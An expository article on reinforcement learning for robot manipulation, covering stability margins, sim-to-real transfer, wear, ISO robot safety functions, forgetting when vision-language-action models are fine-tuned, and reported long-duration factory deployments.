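Gentler movement doesn't have to be slower, but this depends on the choice of penalty. With both penalties, LeCo inserted the aviation connector in a median of 33 steps, compared with 43 without them, because it spent less time pushing a jammed part. With only the penalty for prolonged opposition to the controller, the median rose to 88.5 steps and success fell from 15 to 12 out of 20.

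### Optimal controllers with thin margins

A policy can also be optimal for one set of hardware and fail when the hardware changes slightly. LQG control provided a precise example decades before deep RL. Engineers assume a system with linear equations and random noise of a known size, then calculate the controller that minimises the average of a weighted sum of squared errors and commands. Part of the controller estimates the system's state from noisy readings, because it can't measure everything.

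A stability margin is the amount by which the real system can differ from the model before the controller makes it unstable. *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* (Doyle, 1978) shows that LQG regulators, a type of optimal controller, have no guaranteed stability margin.

His counterexample has two state variables, one command and one noisy measurement. Let $q$ be the weight on errors in the cost and $\sigma$ the strength of the random disturbances. The optimal controller multiplies the estimated state by gains of size $f$, and the estimator corrects itself with gains of size $d$:

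$$f = 2 + \sqrt{4 + q}, \qquad d = 2 + \sqrt{4 + \sigma}$$

Now suppose that the motor delivers $m$ times the commanded force, while the estimator still assumes $m = 1$. Stability requires both

$$1 + (1 - m)\,df > 0 \quad\text{and}\quad d + f - 4 + 2(m - 1)\,df > 0$$

When $q$ and $\sigma$ are large, $df$ is large too, and even a tiny error in $m$ violates one of these conditions.

| $q$ and $\sigma$ | Unstable if the motor is stronger by | Unstable if it is weaker by |
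|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.6% | 12.5% |
| 100 | 0.67% | 6.9% |
| 10,000 | 0.0096% | 0.96% |

Each controller is optimal for its model. A high weight on errors makes the controller react strongly, and the controller relies on an estimate that is wrong whenever the motor differs from the model.

Doyle advised testing the margin of each design. He also suggested giving up some accuracy in the estimator by designing it for extra, fictitious noise. In robust control, the field that grew out of such problems, the engineer specifies a set of possible systems, such as motors up to 20% stronger or weaker, and looks for a controller that keeps all of them stable. This controller usually performs somewhat worse on the nominal system than one designed for that system alone.

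Doyle's result shows that optimality doesn't in general guarantee a stability margin, but it doesn't prove that a neural policy trained by RL has a thin one. Some optimal controllers do have a guaranteed margin. If the controller can measure the full state exactly, for example, the corresponding optimal design remains stable even when the motor delivers only slightly more than half the intended force. RL policies are also nonlinear and rarely optimal, and on most robot arms a separate controller keeps the joints stable whatever the policy commands. Seyde and colleagues found that full-power policies were about as robust as ordinary ones in simulated tests with delayed or noisy sensors.

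A neural policy has no guaranteed margin either. A team can estimate its margin experimentally, in line with Doyle's advice, by multiplying the commands by 0.9 or 1.1, or delaying them by a few hundredths of a second, and measuring when the success rate begins to fall.

### Tricks that work only in the simulator

Training in simulation can add another mismatch, because the policy may rely on physics that differs from the real world's. *Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Safe Control with Force Sensing* (2025) describes a simulated arm that had to push an object to a target. Without force sensing, it learned to shove the object hard and let it slide there, or to roll it. The simulated table had a friction coefficient of 0.03, about as slippery as ice. An object that leaves the gripper at half a metre per second slides 42 cm on such a table, but only 32 cm if the coefficient is 0.04. This change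 in friction would hardly affect a policy that guides the object all the way to the target.

In such a case, the simulator may be accurate apart from one number. In other cases, the policy relies on something real hardware can't do. *Learning Smooth Time-Varying Linear Policies with an Action Jacobian Penalty* notes that RL policies tend to change their commands very rapidly to raise the reward. A simulated motor may follow these changes perfectly, but a real one lags and shakes, and the policy fails.

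The usual remedy is to randomise the physics. The simulator draws new values $\xi$ for friction, mass or motor strength in each attempt, and RL maximises the average return over all of them:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{\xi}\left[G(\pi, \xi)\right]$$

This resembles robust control, but good average performance is weaker than a guarantee because a policy can score well on average even if it fails for the rarest 2% of values.

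Noseworthy and colleagues combined randomised physics with their force limit and transferred the policies to a real robot, which fitted snap connectors and assembled a set of planetary gears. *InsertAnything* (2026) randomises the training conditions and gives the policy readings from a fingertip force sensor. In *Potential-Field Action Representation for Reinforcement Learning in Contact-Rich Manipulation* (2026), a policy trained in simulation controlled a real arm from a grid of starting positions without further training. Its peak force averaged 9.3 newtons. Trials took 7.2 seconds on average, with a range of 4.7 to 18.5 seconds. In some trials, the arm lifted the peg and tried again several times.

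Such caution makes a policy slower or less likely to succeed. Suppose a plug needs a push of at least $F$ newtons, and more than $F + 4$ damages it. If $F$ is always 10, a quick push of 12 newtons always works. If $F$ varies evenly between 8 and 16, no single push works more than half the time. A policy with a force sensor can instead increase the push until the plug moves, which works for every value but takes longer than the quick push. Training on one known value gives the best performance for that value, so training on a wider range is worthwhile only if the real value may vary.

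Randomisation also covers only errors that the simulator's settings can reproduce, so varying friction can't make up for bending that the simulator doesn't model. Voigt and Haddadin point out that contact simulators treat parts as rigid bodies, so they miss how a plastic clip bends or a rubber seal compresses.

### Wear, drift and continued practice

Training on the real robot avoids the simulator's errors, but it fits the policy to that robot in its current condition. Gripper pads wear smooth, sockets loosen, cameras shift on their mounts and joints move differently when warm. Voigt and Haddadin suggest that temperature and microscopic wear may explain some of the variation between their runs, even though each run lasted only 500 attempts.

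Some of this drift is easy to correct. If a camera shows both the plug and the socket, a policy that has learned to bring them together can tolerate a small shift in the camera's mounting, but a policy that has learned where the socket appears in the image can't. Changes in friction or grip don't show in an image, so the robot has to sense force or infer the changes from how the part moves.

In principle, the robot could keep learning while it works. RL Token's Ethernet policy needed only 15 minutes of practice data, far less than the time a gripper takes to wear out. But a nearly perfect policy produces few failures to learn from. At 3,000 insertions a day and 99.9% success, it fails three times a day on average. If wear doubled that to six, the change would be hard to see, since chance alone produces six or more failures on about one day in twelve. Peak force and insertion time can be measured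 on every attempt, so they can reveal wear much sooner.

Continued learning also needs some variation in the robot's movements. If that variation lowered success by half a percentage point, it would cause 15 extra failures a day. If worn pads let the plug slip, a reward for insertion alone would favour squeezing or pushing harder, which wears the pads and the socket faster. The success rate could stay high while the hardware deteriorated. A force penalty would discourage the extra force, but replacing the pads is often the better solution.

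The six-legged robot that found a new gait after losing a leg shows that machines can adapt quickly to a sudden change. It is less clear whether precise insertion policies can keep up with gradual wear. Wang and colleagues, for instance, list friction, clearance and changes of gripper among the variations they have yet to test. A cautious team could retrain on recent data outside working hours, test the new policy before using it, and set a force limit that the policy can't change.

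### When a person steps in

A person reaching across the table is a much larger change than a worn pad. If nobody entered the workspace during practice, avoiding people never affected the return, so training didn't reward the policy for learning it. The robot may treat an arm in the camera image as clutter and move through it. Adding a penalty for hitting people wouldn't solve the problem, because the robot can't practise collisions with real people. Even if it learned to avoid them, it could still fail when the pose or lighting was unfamiliar.

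Industrial safety therefore relies on functions that work whatever the policy commands. ISO (2025), the International Organization for Standardization, revised its standard for industrial robots, ISO 10218, in two parts. The part for robot manufacturers covers these functions, among others:

| Function | What it does |
|---|---|
| Emergency stop | Halts the robot when a person triggers it |
| Protective stop | Halts the robot when a safeguard, such as a door switch, triggers it |
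| Speed limit monitoring | Checks that the robot stays below a set speed |
| Monitored standstill | Checks that a stopped robot remains still |
| Stopping time and distance limiting | Keeps the robot able to stop within set limits |
| Start and restart interlock | Prevents an unintended start or restart |
| Enabling function | Allows movement only while an operator holds a control |

For work close to people, the standard also covers speed and separation monitoring, which keeps the robot a safe distance from people, and power and force limiting, which restricts how hard the robot can press or strike. ISO's part for complete installations adds requirements for guards and sensors, a method for setting the separation distance, and guidance on limits for contact with the body. An installation's risk assessment determines which functions it needs.

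The robot's speed strongly affects that distance. Suppose a person walks towards the robot at 1.6 metres per second, and the robot, moving at 1 metre per second, takes 0.1 seconds to react and 0.3 seconds to brake. The person covers 0.64 metres in that time and the robot 0.25 metres, so the system must trigger the stop while they are at least 0.89 metres apart. If the robot moves twice as fast with the same brakes, the distance rises to 1.92 metres. A robot that RL has made faster may therefore need more space or have to slow down more often when people are near. Slowing down may also put the policy in conditions it didn't encounter in training, so the team should test it with the safety functions active.

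ISO avoids the term "collaborative robot" because only a whole application can be safe for work near people. An application includes the arm, the gripper, the part and the task program. An arm that is safe with a foam block may not be safe with a screwdriver. Retraining a policy also changes the movements that the original risk assessment considered. ISO's standard applies only to workplaces closed to the public, so it doesn't cover a robot folding laundry in someone's home.

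## What single-task training does to other skills

Training a robot on a task with a charger may leave it unable to open a drawer it used to open easily. Two studies from 2026 disagree about how much forgetting RL causes. In one, a simulated robot that practised a single task got worse at handling other objects. In the other, simulated robots practised several tasks in a row and kept almost everything they had learned.

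### How an update for one task reaches another

Suppose practice with the charger changes the shared weights from $\theta$ to $\theta + \Delta$, and $L_{\text{drawer}}$ measures the policy's error at opening drawers. If the policy was already good at drawers, its weights lie near a minimum of this error, where the slope is almost zero. Hu, Shim and colleagues (2026), in *Simple Recipe Works*, therefore approximate the damage with a quadratic term:

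$$L_{\text{drawer}}(\theta + \Delta) \approx L_{\text{drawer}}(\theta) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta^{\top} F \Delta$$

The Fisher information matrix $F$ describes how sensitive the drawer skill is to weight changes in each direction. Even a fairly large change does little harm in an insensitive direction, but doubling a change in a sensitive direction quadruples the damage.

The reward for inserting the charger does not depend on how well the robot handles the drawer, so two updates that improve insertion equally are rewarded equally, even if one of them ruins the drawer skill.

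Humanoid ran into a small version of this problem while developing KinetIQ Ascend, its system for RL on real robots. The policy predicts two seconds of movement at a time, and each new prediction should begin by copying the part of the previous one that is still under way. The policy had learned to do this by imitation, but RL rewarded only the movements after the copied part. In long training runs, the copying got worse, and joints the task didn't need, such as those of the idle arm, slowly drifted out of place. The company fixed the drift by adding a separate penalty for copying errors.

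### From one object to twelve

In *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement*, Korniak, Bagatella and colleagues varied how many tasks a robot practised. A simulated arm running the VLA $\pi_{0.5}$ had to pick up household objects, and each task was one object in one scene. They built five training sets, each containing all the smaller ones, and chose the tasks so that the policy succeeded about 30% of the time in every set before practising.

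| Tasks | Objects × scenes | Objects |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 × 1 | A box or a spatula |
| 4 | 2 × 2 | Both |
| 16 | 4 × 4 | Also cups and tissue paper |
| 64 | 8 × 8 | Also boilers, ladles, pots and spoons |
| 144 | 12 × 12 | Also mugs, soap dispensers, salt and pepper shakers, and fruit and vegetables |

The study compared three ways of learning from practice. The simplest retrains the whole vision-language-action model (VLA) to copy its own successful attempts. Best-of-N leaves the VLA unchanged and trains a critic, which picks the best of 32 movements that the VLA proposes. OGPO also trains a critic, then uses it to retrain the part of the VLA that generates actions.

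After each policy had practised, the researchers tested it in new scenes with the same objects, and on six objects that were in none of the training sets: atomisers, bowls, forks, knives, remote controls and wine bottles. Policies that had practised a single task did worse than the starting policy on the unseen objects, and at best slightly better in unseen scenes. As the number of tasks grew, the two methods with a critic began to improve results in both tests. Their largest gains were 58 percentage points in unseen scenes, to nearly 90% success, and 39 points on unseen objects, to just under 70%. Copying successes helped much less.

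The single-task policies were slightly better on average at the tasks they had practised than the policies trained on many tasks. With Best-of-N, though, 16 separate runs needed 2.9 times as many training updates as one run on 16 tasks to achieve a similar improvement.

The larger sets also involved far more practice in total, since the robot made at least 200 attempts at each task. A separate test held the number of tasks at eight and showed that the kind of variety also mattered. Practising on eight different objects led to a success rate on unseen objects 9.4 percentage points higher than practising on one object in eight scenes. In unseen scenes with that one object, practising in eight scenes was 6.6 points better.

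Average scores also hid losses on particular objects. The table shows success on two of the unseen objects as the training set grew from 64 to 144 tasks, adding soap dispensers and shakers.

| Unseen object | Best-of-N, 64 tasks | Best-of-N, 144 tasks | OGPO, 64 tasks | OGPO, 144 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomiser | 29% | 42% | 42% | 58% |
| Wine bottle | 24% | 44% | 9% | 12% |

OGPO had the higher average, but it left the robot much worse at picking up wine bottles than it had been before any practice. A team that replaced its old policy based only on the average would have lost that skill without noticing.

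### Five tasks in a row

Hu and colleagues asked what happens when a robot learns tasks one after another and can't return to the earlier ones. In their main experiments, the seven-billion-parameter OpenVLA-OFT practised five LIBERO tasks in turn, making 5,120 or 10,240 attempts at each. The reward was 1 or 0, and there was no penalty for moving away from the starting policy. The researchers measured forgetting as the average drop in success between the end of practice on a task and the end of the whole sequence:

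$$\text{forgetting} = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{j=1}^{T-1}\left(S_{j,j} - S_{T,j}\right)$$

Here $T$ is the number of tasks and $S_{i,j}$ is the success rate on task $j$ after practice on the first $i$ tasks. A negative value means the robot kept improving at earlier tasks while it practised later ones. The researchers also tested five tasks per group that the robot never practised.

| LIBERO group | Practised tasks, before and after | Forgetting | Unpractised tasks, before and after | Unpractised tasks, after practising all five together |
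|---|---|---|---|---|
| Varied positions | 56.9% → 81.2% | 0.3 points | 51.5% → 57.1% | 51.2% |
| Varied objects | 55.6% → 93.2% | 1.0 points | 19.6% → 25.4% | 27.6% |
| Long tasks | 83.0% → 89.8% | −2.4 points | 83.4% → 86.6% | 85.2% |

The robot forgot almost nothing and improved slightly on tasks it had not practised. In two of the three groups, it did better on the unpractised tasks than a policy that had practised all five tasks together. Forgetting also stayed below two points when the researchers changed the order of the tasks, gave each task different lighting, or used two other VLAs in other simulators. It remained low in a sequence of 30 tasks.

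This result surprised researchers because training a network on one task after another had usually erased its ability to do the earlier ones. Hu and colleagues traced the result to three features of their method: a large pretrained model, RL rather than imitation, and LoRA, which restricts how the weights can change. They removed each feature in turn on the tasks with varied positions. The table shows changes from the start of training, in percentage points.

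| Version | Practised tasks | Forgetting | Unpractised tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three features | +24.3 | 0.3 | +5.6 |
| Imitation instead of RL | −27.0 | 78.7 | −50.4 |
| Network of 12 million parameters | −53.7 | 11.4 | −56.2 |
| No LoRA | −49.6 | 40.9 | −51.5 |

Every removal eliminated almost all success on the unpractised tasks. The small network's forgetting score looks mild only because it leaves out skill lost before the robot practises a task. By the time the robot reached the later tasks, the network had already lost most of its original skill at them.

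The small network differed in its pretraining as well as its size, so this comparison can't separate their effects. Hu and colleagues argue that size should help because two random directions in a space with billions of dimensions are almost always nearly perpendicular, so an update for one task mostly misses the directions that matter for another. They estimated how sensitive the earlier skills were to changes along the direction of each new update, on a scale from 0 to 1. The average was 0.02 for the large model and 0.16 for the small one.

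### What LoRA restricts

LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, freezes each original weight matrix $W_0$ and learns a correction to it:

$$W = W_0 + BA$$

If $W_0$ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. With a rank of 32, $B$ is 4,096 by 32 and $A$ is 32 by 4,096, so training adjusts about 262,000 numbers, or 1.6% as many. The product $BA$ still changes the whole matrix, but only in 32 independent directions.

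The LoRA adapter for OpenVLA-OFT has around 100 million adjustable numbers, which is plenty for RL. An attempt scored 1 or 0 supplies at most one bit of information about how good it was, so 50,000 attempts supply at most 50,000 bits. A demonstration contains far more information because it specifies an action at every step, which may be why LoRA can limit imitation more than RL.

Hu and colleagues repeated the experiment with a LoRA rank of 512, which produced corrections with almost as high an average rank as those from full fine-tuning. Forgetting was still only 0.6 points, compared with 40.9 for full fine-tuning, so low rank doesn't seem to be what prevents it. They suggest that LoRA prevents forgetting by keeping a few layers from changing much more than the rest.

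The overall size of the change also differed, and was about nine times larger with full fine-tuning than with rank 32. By the quadratic formula, damage grows with the square of the change, so a change nine times larger in the same direction would do about 80 times the damage. Hu and colleagues used the same learning rate for both, although full fine-tuning often needs a smaller one. Full fine-tuning at a smaller rate might have caused much less forgetting, so the comparison may overstate how necessary LoRA is.

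### Why the two studies disagree

The studies differ in several ways that could affect forgetting.

| | Korniak and colleagues | Hu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Practice | One task, or up to 144 together | Usually five tasks in turn |
| Attempts per task | 200 to 300 | 5,120 or 10,240 in the LIBERO tests |
| What training changed in the VLA | Nothing, the action-generating part, or everything | A LoRA adapter |
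| New conditions in the tests | New scenes, or objects of other shapes | Mostly variants of the practised tasks |

The amount of practice can't explain the disagreement, because the robots that practised each task longer forgot less.

The effect on other skills depends on how much of the VLA is retrained. Korniak and colleagues tested this on the set of 64 tasks, using the method that copies successes. Retraining the whole VLA lowered success on unseen objects by 10.6 points, while retraining only the action-generating part lowered it by 2.2. But on the practised tasks and in unseen scenes, full retraining did more than 12 points better than partial retraining, which hardly improved on the starting policy. These figures come from training the robot to imitate its own successes on many tasks, so they don't measure the effect of RL on a single task.

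A robot can also get worse at other tasks when its policy's weights haven't changed. Best-of-N leaves the VLA unchanged, yet after practice on one or four objects, the robot did worse than the starting policy on unseen objects. It did better than the starting policy only after practising on eight. The critic had probably learned which movements suit a box and then chose similar ones for a fork. The VLA could still produce a better movement, and switching the critic off would restore the old behaviour. If training had overwritten the weights, restoring it would require a saved copy.

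The source of the training data is another possible explanation. In RL, the robot learns from actions its current policy chose, called on-policy data. In the softmax example with the three paths to a socket, RL changed the number for each path by $p_i(r_i - J)$, where $p_i$ is the path's probability, $r_i$ its reward and $J$ the average reward. For a successful path with a probability of 0.001 and an average reward of 0.5, the change is 0.0005. A demonstration of the same path would change the number by $1 - p_i$, or 0.999. Imitation can therefore quickly move a policy towards behaviour it almost never showed, while RL mostly adjusts what the policy already does.

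This fits the heavy forgetting that Hu and colleagues saw when they replaced RL with imitation. On-policy data may help a policy retain other skills, but it isn't sufficient. Korniak and colleagues found that copying the robot's own successes, which also uses data the policy generated, retained other skills less well than the methods with a critic. Hu and colleagues found that on-policy RL without LoRA didn't prevent forgetting.

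The number of tasks clearly mattered in the picking experiments, but it is a less convincing explanation for the other study. There, a robot learning LIBERO tasks in sequence did slightly better than the starting policy on each upcoming task before practising it. The average gain was between 0.5 and 7.1 points, depending on the group. These averages include the second task, which the robot reached after practising only one.

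Finally, the two teams tested different kinds of novelty. In the LIBERO group with varied positions, the robot always put a black bowl on a plate, and only the bowl's starting position changed. In the group with varied objects, it put a different grocery item into the same basket in each task. A wine bottle needs a different grasp from a box, so varying the object is a harder test of how practice on a box affects other skills.

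The unpractised LIBERO tasks were probably not new to the robot either. The starting policy for the long tasks had learned from 432 demonstrations and already succeeded on 83.4% of the unpractised ones, which would be unlikely if nobody had demonstrated them. The tests therefore mainly measure whether RL preserves skills learned by imitation, and are weaker evidence of whether it teaches unfamiliar ones.

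Results within each study also suggest that training helps more on similar tasks. When Korniak and colleagues trained a robot on either a box or a spatula and tested it on a knife, practice with the similarly shaped spatula helped more, at least for the methods with a critic. They also trained on up to 64 LIBERO tasks and tested on 25 others that often had quite different layouts and goals. Neither method they tried improved success on the new tasks, though Best-of-N reduced it only slightly.

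The most likely explanation is that training changed the weights only to a limited extent and the test tasks were similar to the training tasks. Researchers could separate these two factors by training a LoRA adapter on a single box with the RL method of Hu and colleagues, then testing it on wine bottles. Hu and colleagues also report that VLAs that generate continuous movements from noise, such as $\pi_{0.5}$, often need tighter limits on the adapter, so their result for OpenVLA-OFT may not hold for every model without adjustment.

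### Bottles, cans and soft bags

Both studies took place in simulation. Humanoid's own write-up of KinetIQ Ascend, which appeared by early July 2026, addresses a similar question with a real two-armed robot that took items from a cluttered container and handed them to a person. The robot practised only with water bottles during about three days of RL, and its success rate with them rose from 80% to 98%.

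| Object | Practised during RL | Change in throughput |
|---|---|---|
| Water bottles | Yes | +85% |
| Snack cans | No | +40% |
| Soft bags | No | +13% |

Practising with bottles also improved the robot's handling of cans and bags. The gain was larger for cans, which are similar in shape to bottles. The company notes that the robot was already good at handling bags, and that bags need a different grasp, which it had no chance to practise. Part of the improvement with both objects may also come from faster movement rather than better grasping.

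The starting policy had learned from demonstrations with all three kinds of object, so RL on bottles improved and preserved skills the robot already had, much as in the LIBERO experiments. Cans would have been a harder test if the demonstrations had not included them.

Humanoid also tested whether the robot still followed operators' instructions about which arm to use, which it hadn't practised during RL. It did, even when the container stood beside the other arm. In another job, the robot had to feed steel rings onto a conveyor but practised only picking them out of a bin. It could still carry them to the conveyor afterwards, and throughput for the whole job rose 42%, from 291 rings an hour to 412.

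The company measured these results itself, but it ran the frozen starting policy in about one in ten training attempts to control for changes in the surroundings. In one run, the reward rose from about 0.6 to 0.75, but the frozen policy's reward rose just as much, so RL had contributed nothing. The same comparison could detect forgetting if it included other tasks.

### Protecting skills during practice

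RL Token and MIDAS freeze the VLA and train a small add-on, which leaves the old policy unchanged. With the add-on switched off, the robot can open drawers as well as before, but the add-on may interfere with other tasks while it is running, as the critic did in Best-of-N. A person or a program must therefore decide when to use it, as the human operator did in RL Token.

Each task can also have its own LoRA adapter, loaded when needed. On the LIBERO tasks with varied positions, Hu and colleagues compared this with several other ways to protect existing skills.

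| Method | Success on practised tasks | Forgetting | Change on unpractised tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| One adapter, no protection | 81.2% | 0.3 points | +5.6 points |
| A separate adapter for each task | 79.6% | 0 | 0 |
| Replaying old demonstrations | 80.2% | 0.6 points | −2.3 points |
| Penalising changes to important weights | 66.1% | 0.7 points | +1.1 points |

Separate adapters can't overwrite one another, which rules out forgetting, but the robot also can't use what it learns in one task to improve at the next. The penalty in the last row, elastic weight consolidation, uses the Fisher information to discourage changes to the weights most strongly where they would affect earlier tasks most. Here it also prevented much of the new learning.

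None of the protections against forgetting beat the unprotected adapter on the practised tasks. But the unprotected adapter forgot so little that the protections had almost nothing to prevent. They might be more useful with full fine-tuning, or when the tasks have less in common.

Anchoring a policy to the one it started from might also prevent forgetting. In *Leveraging Offline Supervision for Efficient and Generalizable Reinforcement Learning*, Poyarkov, Staroverov and Panov (2026) tested an anchor on the simulated pick-and-place task that Liu and colleagues had used to compare RL with imitation. They trained a LoRA adapter on OpenVLA with PPO and penalised the policy's KL divergence from a frozen imitation policy. The penalty had full strength for the first 100,000 steps, then faded to zero by step 300,000.

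| Training | Usual conditions | Altered conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 82% | 62% |
| RL, 1 million steps | 75% | 64% |
| RL with the anchor, 1 million steps | 93% | 77% |
| RL, 2 million steps | 92% | 77% |

The anchor halved the practice needed without making the robot less robust. It did not restrict the policy for the last 700,000 steps, so it probably helped mainly by guiding early learning.

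These tests all used the same kind of task, so they don't show whether the anchor protects other skills. It may not, because the penalty compares the two policies on images from the current practice, and practising with a charger produces no images of drawers. The anchor restrains drawer movements only indirectly, through the weights that both tasks share. Protecting other skills directly requires data from those tasks, either replayed from old recordings or collected by practising them too.

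### Copying specialists into a generalist

Another approach, called distillation, is to train specialists separately and then train one general model on recordings of their work. Xu, Li and colleagues (2024) did this in *RLDG* with precise tasks on a real arm. They used HIL-SERL to train separate specialists for USB, Ethernet and VGA connectors, then recorded each specialist repeating its task. With equal numbers of recordings from each, they fine-tuned two general policies, OpenVLA and Octo, by imitation. They avoided applying RL directly to the general policies because they expected it to be unstable, resource-intensive and likely to cause forgetting.

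Fine-tuning the same models on the specialists' recordings instead of an equal number of successful human demonstrations gave success rates that were on average 30% higher on precise tasks, such as connector insertion, and 50% higher in new situations. The new situations included four connectors that none of the specialists had practised, among them HDMI and USB-C. Matching these results with human demonstrations would have taken six to ten times as many demonstrations.

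The MIDAS experiments seem to contradict this, because a VLA trained on the robot's successes coped worse with moved objects than one trained on human demonstrations. The range of the recordings probably explains the difference, since a model that copies a specialist with a narrow range will have the same narrow range. The MIDAS recordings all came from nearly the same scenes, whereas *RLDG* found that the specialists' recordings covered more situations than the human ones and contained better actions.

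The connector tests also measured how well a trained skill transfers to similar parts, but not whether OpenVLA and Octo kept unrelated skills after fine-tuning. Adding the specialists' recordings to the general model's full training data, as Physical Intelligence did with $\pi_{0.7}$, is a safer way to preserve those skills.

### Does $\pi_{0.7}$ make specialists unnecessary?

Ai and colleagues report that $\pi_{0.7}$ matches RL specialists "out of the box", without post-training for each task. Nobody fine-tuned the model for espresso, laundry or boxes, but its training data covered all three jobs and included recordings from the specialists' practice, which the paper describes as a kind of distillation.

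Such recordings are hard to combine because they range from excellent to clumsy, and a model that copies all of them may learn something in between. Ai and colleagues therefore labelled each recording with its length, a quality score from 1 to 5, and whether the robot was making a mistake. During training, the model learned how movements differ with these labels. In use, it is always given labels for a quality score of 5, no mistakes, and a duration that only the fastest 15% of recordings achieved. RECAP uses its "positive" label in a similar way.

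The researchers tested the labels by training eight versions of the model with different amounts of laundry data. Performance improved as they added lower-quality recordings with labels, but without labels, more data could make the model worse. Leaving out the labels also significantly reduced performance, particularly throughput, on the jobs that the specialists had practised.

Variety in $\pi_{0.7}$'s training data mattered too. Removing the fifth of the robot data that covered the widest range of tasks substantially lowered success on short new tasks, while removing a random fifth lowered it much less. This agrees with the picking experiments, although $\pi_{0.7}$ learned from recordings rather than by practising.

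The model also handles instructions that conflict with its training data. In that data, robots always put rubbish in the bin and dishes in a tub. When asked to do the reverse, $\pi_{0.7}$ did much better than $\pi_{0.5}$ and $\pi_{0.6}$, so it was less prone to repeating the familiar task.

The generalist is still less reliable on unfamiliar tasks. Ai and colleagues report success rates often above 90% on tasks in the training data, and 60% to 80% on new tasks or new combinations of task and robot. They caution that, with so much data, it is hard to know which tasks are truly new. The comparison with RL specialists covered tasks involving coffee, laundry and boxes, which tolerate larger errors than fitting a connector, so it doesn't establish that a generalist can match a specialist in the last millimetre of an insertion.

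$\pi_{0.7}$ does not remove the need for specialists, since some of its best training data came from them. To teach it to handle a new connector in the same way, a team would train a specialist, record it at work and add the recordings to the general model's next training run. A factory that needs a robot to handle the connector next week could use the specialist until the general model is ready.

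## What long runs of repetitive work show

In a laboratory, somebody usually resets the scene after each attempt, but on a production line each attempt starts from whatever the last one left behind. Even a small failure rate adds up over thousands of repetitions. Several companies have published runs of one job that lasted hours, days or months. These runs can show how reliably a robot works under its usual conditions, but few companies deliberately changed those conditions, and several did not disclose how they trained the robot.

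### Six days on a tablet line

In June 2026, the Chinese robot maker AgiBot broadcast eight of its G2 robots live from a factory in Nanchang run by the electronics manufacturer Longcheer. The robots took tablets off a conveyor, put them into test machines and sorted the good from the defective. According to AgiBot (2026), they worked for more than 64 hours over six days and performed 64,828 tasks with a success rate of 99.99%. The line's output was 17,625 tablets.

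The number of failures depends on what the 99.99% success rate refers to. Yangtse Evening Post's *机器人工厂实地打工！智元精灵G2六天全透明直播产线作业成功率99.99%* (2026) gives the number of operations as 17,625, which would mean one or two failures. If the rate refers to the 64,828 tasks, there were between four and nine. There were about 3.7 tasks per tablet and the line ran four kinds of test, so a task was probably one visit to a test machine. At four visits per tablet, a 99.99% success rate per visit would still mean a problem with about one tablet in 2,500.

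Shanghai Observer's *打破两个全球纪录，智元第1.5万台机器人下线，6天直播成功率99.99%* (2026) describes one failure early in the broadcast, when a communication fault kept a test machine from closing its door. Two tablets ended up stacked, a person had to separate them, and the success rate fell to about 99.96%. The robots reported the fault and moved to other stations, and the interruption lasted about two minutes. The policy's movements may have been faultless, so the line's success rate partly measures the equipment around the robot.

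The robots worked beside people on a live line, where timing and position varied slightly. But they had been there since mid-March, and in those roughly 100 days the factory had found and fixed about 60 problems, including collisions after sensor errors, robots losing track of their position when the surroundings changed, and missing commands. The 99.99% figure was therefore measured after months of debugging, and a new line could do much worse.

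AgiBot's announcement doesn't give the training method. The company had tried reinforcement learning (RL) on a Longcheer line the year before, according to The Robot Report's *AgiBot deploys its Real-World Reinforcement Learning system* (2025). AAP's *AGIBOT Makes Debut at Fortune Event with Full-Size Humanoid Robot AGIBOT A2* describes a mixture of imitation, RL on pilot lines and simulation. Neither article establishes how the robots in the broadcast were trained, so those robots' record is not evidence about RL.

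### Napkins, juice and car parts

Dyna Robotics, a Californian company, had a pair of stationary arms fold napkins to restaurant standards for 24 hours. *Dyna Robotics unveils ‘breakthrough in robust, real-world embodied AI’* (Allinson, 2025) reports more than 700 napkins folded, a success rate above 99.4%, no human intervention and 60% of human speed. *A Robot Learns How to Fold Napkins* (Pierce, 2025) puts the total at more than 850. SiliconANGLE (2025) describes the run as an internal test and reports that reinforcement learning played a part. A reward model scored the robot's behaviour during training.

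Dyna's earlier models typically lost stability after an hour or two and needed a person to correct them. The new model must have recovered from most of its mistakes. If every failed fold had stopped the robot for good, it would have had only a 1.5% chance of getting through 700 napkins at a failure rate of 0.6%. A laboratory test with a reset after every attempt can't measure recovery. Dyna's comparison with its earlier models suggests that the new training helped, but it doesn't separate the effect of RL from that of the other changes. Dyna's robots now work up to 16 hours a day in hotels and laundries, according to heise online.

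*RL-100* (2025) describes another robot trained with RL, which made fresh juice for visitors to a shopping mall. It worked for seven hours without a failure, in surroundings where it had not trained. The number of drinks is missing for both this run and Physical Intelligence's espresso run, so a failure rate can't be calculated for either. All three cases show that a policy trained with RL can keep working for a long time. Measuring what RL contributed would require running an imitation policy for just as long on the same job.

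The longest deployment is Figure's, at the BMW plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina. *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* reports that Figure's humanoid robots ran for 1,250 hours over 11 months and loaded more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts into a welding fixture. The robots had to place each part to within 5 mm, and a cycle counted as a success only if all three parts were loaded correctly. The target was a success rate above 99% per shift with no human interventions, but Figure doesn't give the rates it achieved.

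Ninety thousand parts at three per cycle is about 30,000 cycles, an average of 24 an hour, or one every 150 seconds. The required cycle time was 84 seconds, so the robots may have spent part of their running time waiting for the line. In a ten-hour shift of 240 cycles, a robot could fail twice and still meet the 99% target. The forearm was the most common hardware failure. The operation was small. Assembly Magazine (2025) reports two robots, and Fortune (2025) quotes BMW as describing a single robot on one limited chore, weeks after Figure's chief executive had spoken of a "fleet". Figure's account doesn't state the training method, so this case isn't evidence for or against RL either.

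Simplexity Robotics trained a robot to load metal parts into two lathes, with about 0.5 mm of clearance, and announced 100% success at the insertion. The company didn't give the number of trials, and it showed the demonstration at five times normal speed, according to Le Fil Robotique's *Simplexity Robotics entraîne un seul robot à servir deux tours CNC* (2026). The robot learned from 600 real recordings, and a separately trained evaluator chooses among its proposed movements, but the description doesn't establish whether either was trained with RL.

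### What counts as a failure

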